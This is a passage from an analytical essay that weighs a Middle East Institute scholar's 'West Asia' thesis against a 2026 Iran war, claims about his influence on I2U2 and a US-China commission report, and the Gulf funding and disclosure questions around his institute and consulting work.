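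Soliman could reply that the administration had changed its view of the threat, since it bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, a month after the visit. Carchidi doubts this, because those strikes were narrow and the official reasons for the 2026 war kept shifting. He suspects that capturing Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 had made removing a foreign leader look easy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Months of War With Iran, With Steven Cook*, Cook, a Middle East specialist, said more bluntly that Trump "went to war based on a feeling". Either way, the June strikes are a problem for Soliman because they showed, months before the book came out, that technology deals with the Gulf would not keep Washington from using force nearby.

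Carchidi concludes that the war counts only against Soliman's account of how Washington makes decisions in the near term, not against his analysis of the region or his recommendations. This seems right about Soliman's forecast, since India's trade with the Gulf doesn't depend on one president's consistency, and several months of war can't settle a prediction about decades.

It seems too generous about the recommendations. Building a regional order requires a coordinator that partners trust to consult them. If an American president may start a regional war with almost no notice, Gulf governments have good reason to want defenses that work without the United States. The war makes shared air defense look more necessary and American leadership of it less dependable.

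Soliman has partly adjusted to this. He told The Geopolitical Desk that the Gulf would put more into its own military capacity but was not looking to replace the United States. In his May article on the data-center strikes, he also allowed for a collective Gulf defense. He did not say in either place whether he had misread Trump's visit. He kept presenting the thesis during the war, including at AGSI's *Book Talk* (2026) in March and on Chain Reaction's podcast *American Grand Strategy in West Asia* (2026) in June.

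Energy is a separate difficulty. Soliman's slogan for the new US-Gulf relationship is "Compute, not Crude". Decode39's *War in Iran shakes West Asia*, an otherwise admiring review, objects that this underrates oil and gas, as the disruption of the Strait of Hormuz showed. Soliman has since argued that Asia's dependence on Gulf energy may strengthen the case for building industry in the Gulf. That may be true, but it largely abandons the slogan. By his own account, oil and gas revenue also pays for the Gulf's move away from both, so a closed strait threatens the AI plans too.

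### Whether the coalitions could hold

The American Conservative shares Soliman's wish for a smaller American role but doubts that his partners can manage without Washington. Its reviewer borrows from the political scientist Samuel Huntington the idea of an "anchor state", a country strong enough to settle quarrels among its neighbors. West Asia has several powers of similar size and no anchor, so each has a reason to undermine the others. Soliman told Decode39 that the age of rigid alliances was over and that overlapping coalitions would replace them. He also said the region had too few institutions to contain disputes, which is close to the reviewer's complaint.

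The Palestinian question is the hardest of these disputes. Soliman makes a "realpolitik case" for a Palestinian state. He argues that Gulf rulers want Israeli technology and help against Iran, but their publics expect progress for the Palestinians, and Saudi Arabia has made such progress a condition of normal relations. The reviewer accepts this logic but notes that Israeli leaders have all but ruled out such a state. Soliman explains why Israel would benefit from changing course, but he gives much less reason to expect that it will.

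The same reviewer suspects that the India-Middle East-Europe Economic Corridor (IMEC), a planned route of ports, railways and cables, is already dead. Soliman treats IMEC as the clearest expression of West Asia. Moment reports that Gulf officials were still planning ports and rail links two months into the Gaza war, which shows interest but not a working corridor.

The war has also divided possible members. New Lines Magazine's *Two Gulf Elders Sketch a Postwar Order* (2026) describes how Hamad bin Jassim Al Thani, a former Qatari prime minister, and the Saudi prince Turki al-Faisal came to see Israel as a regional threat and sketched a Gulf alliance that might leave out the UAE. Neither man speaks for a government, but with Israeli troops in the UAE and prominent Saudis and Qataris wary of Israel, the region looks more like the narrow alignment in Soliman's 2021 essay than the broad order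 in his book.

Small Wars Journal's *Book Review* (2026) is the most favorable of the American reviews. The reviewer, Edwin Lax, serves in the US Air Force and lists past experience at the Middle East Institute. He thinks events have proved Soliman right, and that the Navy's maintenance backlogs and the Army's recruiting shortfalls confirm that the United States is overstretched.

Even so, Lax asks who would command the coalitions and how countries with different laws would agree on when to shoot. Members of a shared air defense would have to settle these questions before an attack, since a missile leaves them only minutes to decide who fires.

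## His influence, and the funding of the Middle East Institute

The National Interest reported in its profile of Soliman that his writings "are credited with establishing the foundation" for I2U2, the diplomatic group of India, Israel, the UAE and the United States. This is the boldest claim about his influence, but the magazine did not say who credits him.

The magazine's profile quotes three people, and none of them makes the claim. Thomas McLarty, who founded the firm that employs Soliman, calls him "part of the next generation of top foreign policy leaders". Nikolas Gvosdev, a professor at the US Naval War College, edits *Orbis*, the journal of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, where Soliman is now a non-resident senior fellow. C. Raja Mohan, an Indian foreign policy analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, seems to be the most independent of the three. He places Soliman in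 a small group of scholars who neither defer to Western thinking about world affairs nor defy it. The magazine may also have a tie to Soliman. The biography that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission posted for his 2024 testimony lists it among the outlets he had "written for or been quoted by".

Gvosdev's remarks are the best evidence in the profile of Soliman's influence. He calls Soliman one of the "godfathers" of a "trans-oceanic" concept that Gvosdev and others developed, particularly at the Naval War College, to teach future national security leaders how trade connects distant regions. As one of its developers, Gvosdev should know where the concept came from. But influence on a course for officers does not show that Soliman laid the foundation for a diplomatic group.

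### The claim about I2U2

The dates are consistent with Soliman having had some influence. He published his essay on an alliance of India, Israel and the UAE in July 2021. The foreign ministers of those three countries and the United States first met as a group that October, and the four leaders held their first summit in July 2022.

Three months is probably long enough for an idea to reach a foreign ministry, but I2U2 may not have depended on Soliman's essay. He argued in it that the three countries were already moving closer together. If he was right, their diplomats had good reasons to take part in I2U2 whether or not they had read him.

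Soliman could still have given officials a useful way to describe what they were doing. A participant's recollection or an official document citing him would be good evidence, but the magazine offers neither. Evidence that governments took up the less obvious parts of his plan would also help. According to The National Interest, he wanted the alliance to add Egypt and Saudi Arabia and eventually connect with the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia), but I2U2 has only its four members. Soliman himself made a more modest claim than the magazine did, telling Moment that the group was an early result of the logic he had described.

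The National Interest presents him as one of Washington's "Grey Men", strategists who avoid publicity and whose ideas are better known than their names. That description makes his influence almost impossible to disprove, because a lack of public evidence can be taken as a sign of it. It also doesn't suit him very well, since by April 2024 his biography listed appearances on the BBC, France 24 and Deutsche Welle. The Geopolitical Desk calls him a frequent presence on global television and says that senior officials in several governments rely on him, but it doesn't name any of them.

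### What became of his testimony

The influence of his testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is easier to trace because the Commission published its conclusions. It sent its annual report to Congress on November 19, 2024. According to the Commission's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024), the report drew on testimony from 59 expert witnesses at six hearings.

*China and the Middle East* (2024), the regional chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's report, quotes Soliman in a passage on the Digital Silk Road, China's effort to establish its technology companies in foreign markets. He observes that "technology statecraft" lets Beijing build a position in the region without a conventional military expansion. The quoted sentence is in neither his written nor his oral testimony, so the Commission's staff presumably found it in his other work.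 They evidently took him seriously as an analyst of China.

His main proposal, a technology dialogue with Middle Eastern partners, is not among the chapter's two recommendations. The Commission instead called for an intelligence study of China's purchases of Iranian oil and for the American representative at the International Maritime Organization to press China to obey shipping safety rules.

This alone is weak evidence against Soliman, since other witnesses had the same experience. Erica Downs, an energy specialist at Columbia University, testified on the same panel, and the chapter cites her repeatedly. She recommended only an annual report on the use of China's currency in the energy trade, and the chapter doesn't recommend that either.

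Soliman had urged Washington not to see its Gulf partners solely through its rivalry with China. He does not seem to have persuaded the Commission on this point. In the chapter, it describes the Gulf as "a new arena in U.S.-China technology competition" and warns that AI partnerships there could let sensitive technology reach China.

The chapter came closer to Soliman's view on G42. It presents the company's break with Chinese firms as a possible way to separate Gulf companies from Chinese technology, and Soliman had called G42's deal with Microsoft a model. However, the hearing transcript shows that he first mentioned the deal only as an example of a few people meeting to settle problems that a permanent dialogue could handle. He called it a model later, when Commissioner Jonathan Stivers brought up G42's promise to cut its Chinese ties and asked whether this was a "success story". The Commission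 could easily have reached the same view without him.

If Washington starts a technology dialogue with the Gulf, it will be hard to trace it to his testimony. He told the commissioners that the idea was "not really new", because the United States already held similar talks with allies and partners, including India, Japan, South Korea and Israel. His influence on the November 2025 approval of chip exports to G42 and Humain is also hard to establish. He had argued for such sales, but Nvidia wanted to sell the chips and two wealthy governments wanted their companies to have them, and all three had more influence in Washington than a think tank scholar.

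### Who pays the Institute

Gulf governments also help to pay for the Middle East Institute. In its list of contributors for 2023, the Middle East Institute gives these amounts for donors based in the Gulf or owned by Gulf companies:

| Donor | Contribution in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Embassy of the UAE | $1,775,000 |
| Think Research and Advisory / SRMG, a Saudi media group (event sponsorship) | $833,455 |
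| Embassy of Qatar | $375,000 |
| Aramco Americas, part of the Saudi state oil company | $200,000 |
| Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund | $100,000 |
| Abu Dhabi Music & Arts Festival | $54,496 |
| Embassy of Saudi Arabia | $25,000 |
| Zain Kuwait, a telecoms company | $25,000 |
| Embassy of Bahrain | $10,000 |
| First Abu Dhabi Bank | $10,000 |

The listed contributions, each at least $1,000, total about $5.7 million. The UAE's embassy alone gave 31% of that, and the donors in the table gave about 60%. Western companies gave much less. Chevron gave $60,000, ExxonMobil $40,000 and the arms maker Lockheed Martin about $25,000. The US State Department's intelligence bureau gave $133,569.

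The list includes Mubadala, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission names as a backer of G42, but not Nvidia, Microsoft or G42 itself. So in the year before Soliman praised G42's deal with Microsoft at the hearing, his employer received money from one of G42's investors. The list doesn't show which of the Institute's programs received the money. The clearest record of funding for Soliman's own work is for *From Crude to Compute*, which the policy arm of an American venture capital firm supported.

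The UAE once gave the Institute far more. *Gulf Government Gave Secret $20 Million Gift To D.C. Think Tank* (The Intercept, 2017) reported, based on the leaked emails of the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, that the country was on course to contribute $20 million over two years. Under the agreement, the Institute would hire experts to counter "egregious misperceptions about the region". The money passed through a think tank in Abu Dhabi, and a follow-up by The Intercept (2017) traced it to funds meant for economic development in the UAE.

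The two years that gift covered had ended by 2018–2019, when Soliman was still a student at Georgetown, and the embassy's payment in 2023 was much closer to the $1.5 million a year that Otaiba had mentioned in 2013. The emails are still a useful example of direct evidence that a donor was involved in a scholar's work. In one, an Atlantic Council scholar who moved to the Middle East Institute later that year sent Otaiba a draft foreword to edit.

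### Disclosure and independence

The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors a more restrained American foreign policy, tracks this kind of funding. In *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*, its researcher Nick Cleveland-Stout argues that openness about research funding "should be a minimum requirement for credibility". About 40% of the think tanks the institute tracks disclose no donors. The Middle East Institute's 2023 list, which gives exact amounts, meets that minimum and is more informative than the broad ranges some other think tanks publish, but it helps only readers who look for it.

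Disclosing funding also doesn't remove the pressure it can create. In The Signal's *A ‘known unknown’* (2025), Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute explains how a donor can influence research without giving any orders. Scholars who know that a government sends their employer a seven-figure check every year will hesitate before criticizing it, and their managers may object if they criticize it too often. Freeman was speaking about think tanks in general, but the UAE did give the Middle East Institute a seven-figure sum in 2023. By his count, the UAE gave leading American think tanks nearly $17 million between 2019 and 2023, more than any other foreign government.

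The Middle East Institute says that its scholars have complete research independence and that donors must accept its control over what it publishes. It also bars staff and scholars from work that would require registering as a foreign government's agent. These rules are sensible, but outsiders cannot tell how well they counter the hesitation Freeman describes. The Institute also says that it takes no positions on particular issues, which is hard to reconcile with the five recommendations for the AI Action Plan that it sent to the US government in its own name.

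It is hard to tell from a scholar's silence whether donors influenced him, as one exchange at the 2024 hearing shows. Commissioner Aaron Friedberg asked Soliman whether Chinese companies had helped governments in the region to watch their own people. Soliman replied that Huawei supplied hardware but that he was "not really aware" of its use for surveillance. The Commission later called Chinese surveillance technology in the region a concern in its chapter. A scholar might give Soliman's answer to spare Gulf donors or because he hadn't studied the question. Moments earlier, Soliman had estimated that Chinese companies had built almost half of the Gulf's IT networks, which did not help the case for trusting the Gulf with American chips.

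Agreement between a scholar and a donor is also hard to interpret. Soliman was writing about Gulf unity against Iran before he worked for the Institute, so his interest in the Gulf states as partners didn't begin there. Donors may also choose a think tank because they already agree with its scholars. We can't tell from the Institute's list of funders what Soliman would have written with different funding. The Intercept's reporting, the donor list and Quincy's research don't link any donor to anything he has written.

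### His work for companies

Soliman's second job, advising companies at McLarty Associates, raises a separate question about disclosure, because those clients pay the firm and do not have to appear on any donor list. The Commission's biography for the hearing omits McLarty, although it includes his fellowship at Third Way and his places on two advisory boards. Friedberg introduced him only as a program director at the Middle East Institute, and Soliman did not mention McLarty in his oral statement, written statement or answers to questions.

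He did tell the commissioners that his views were his own and not the Institute's. When Stivers asked about G42, he said that he had no inside information and was only assuming that the US government had obtained safeguards. Nobody at the hearing asked about outside work, and nothing in the record explains the omission. The Middle East Institute's current biography of Soliman does name McLarty.

The Institute's present rules would not necessarily have made the job public. They list consulting as a possible conflict of interest, and scholars must report such work to the Institute when they join and every year afterwards. The Institute only "reserves the right" to make it public if it discovers a conflict. Scholars who testify to Congress must also disclose any of the Institute's grants that relate to their testimony, but the rule doesn't mention private clients. The policy is undated, so it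 may not have applied in April 2024, and it is unclear whether the Institute would apply the testimony rule to a commission that advises Congress.

Commissioners had good reason to want to know about the job, because a client of the firm might have gained from the technology licensing changes Soliman was recommending.

Soliman told The Geopolitical Desk that his corporate work made the idea of West Asia clear to him "early on", because companies were already treating the Gulf, India and Africa as a connected market. This links his clients' business to his ideas, but only in the ordinary way that people learn from their jobs. No source cited here shows that a client told him what to argue.
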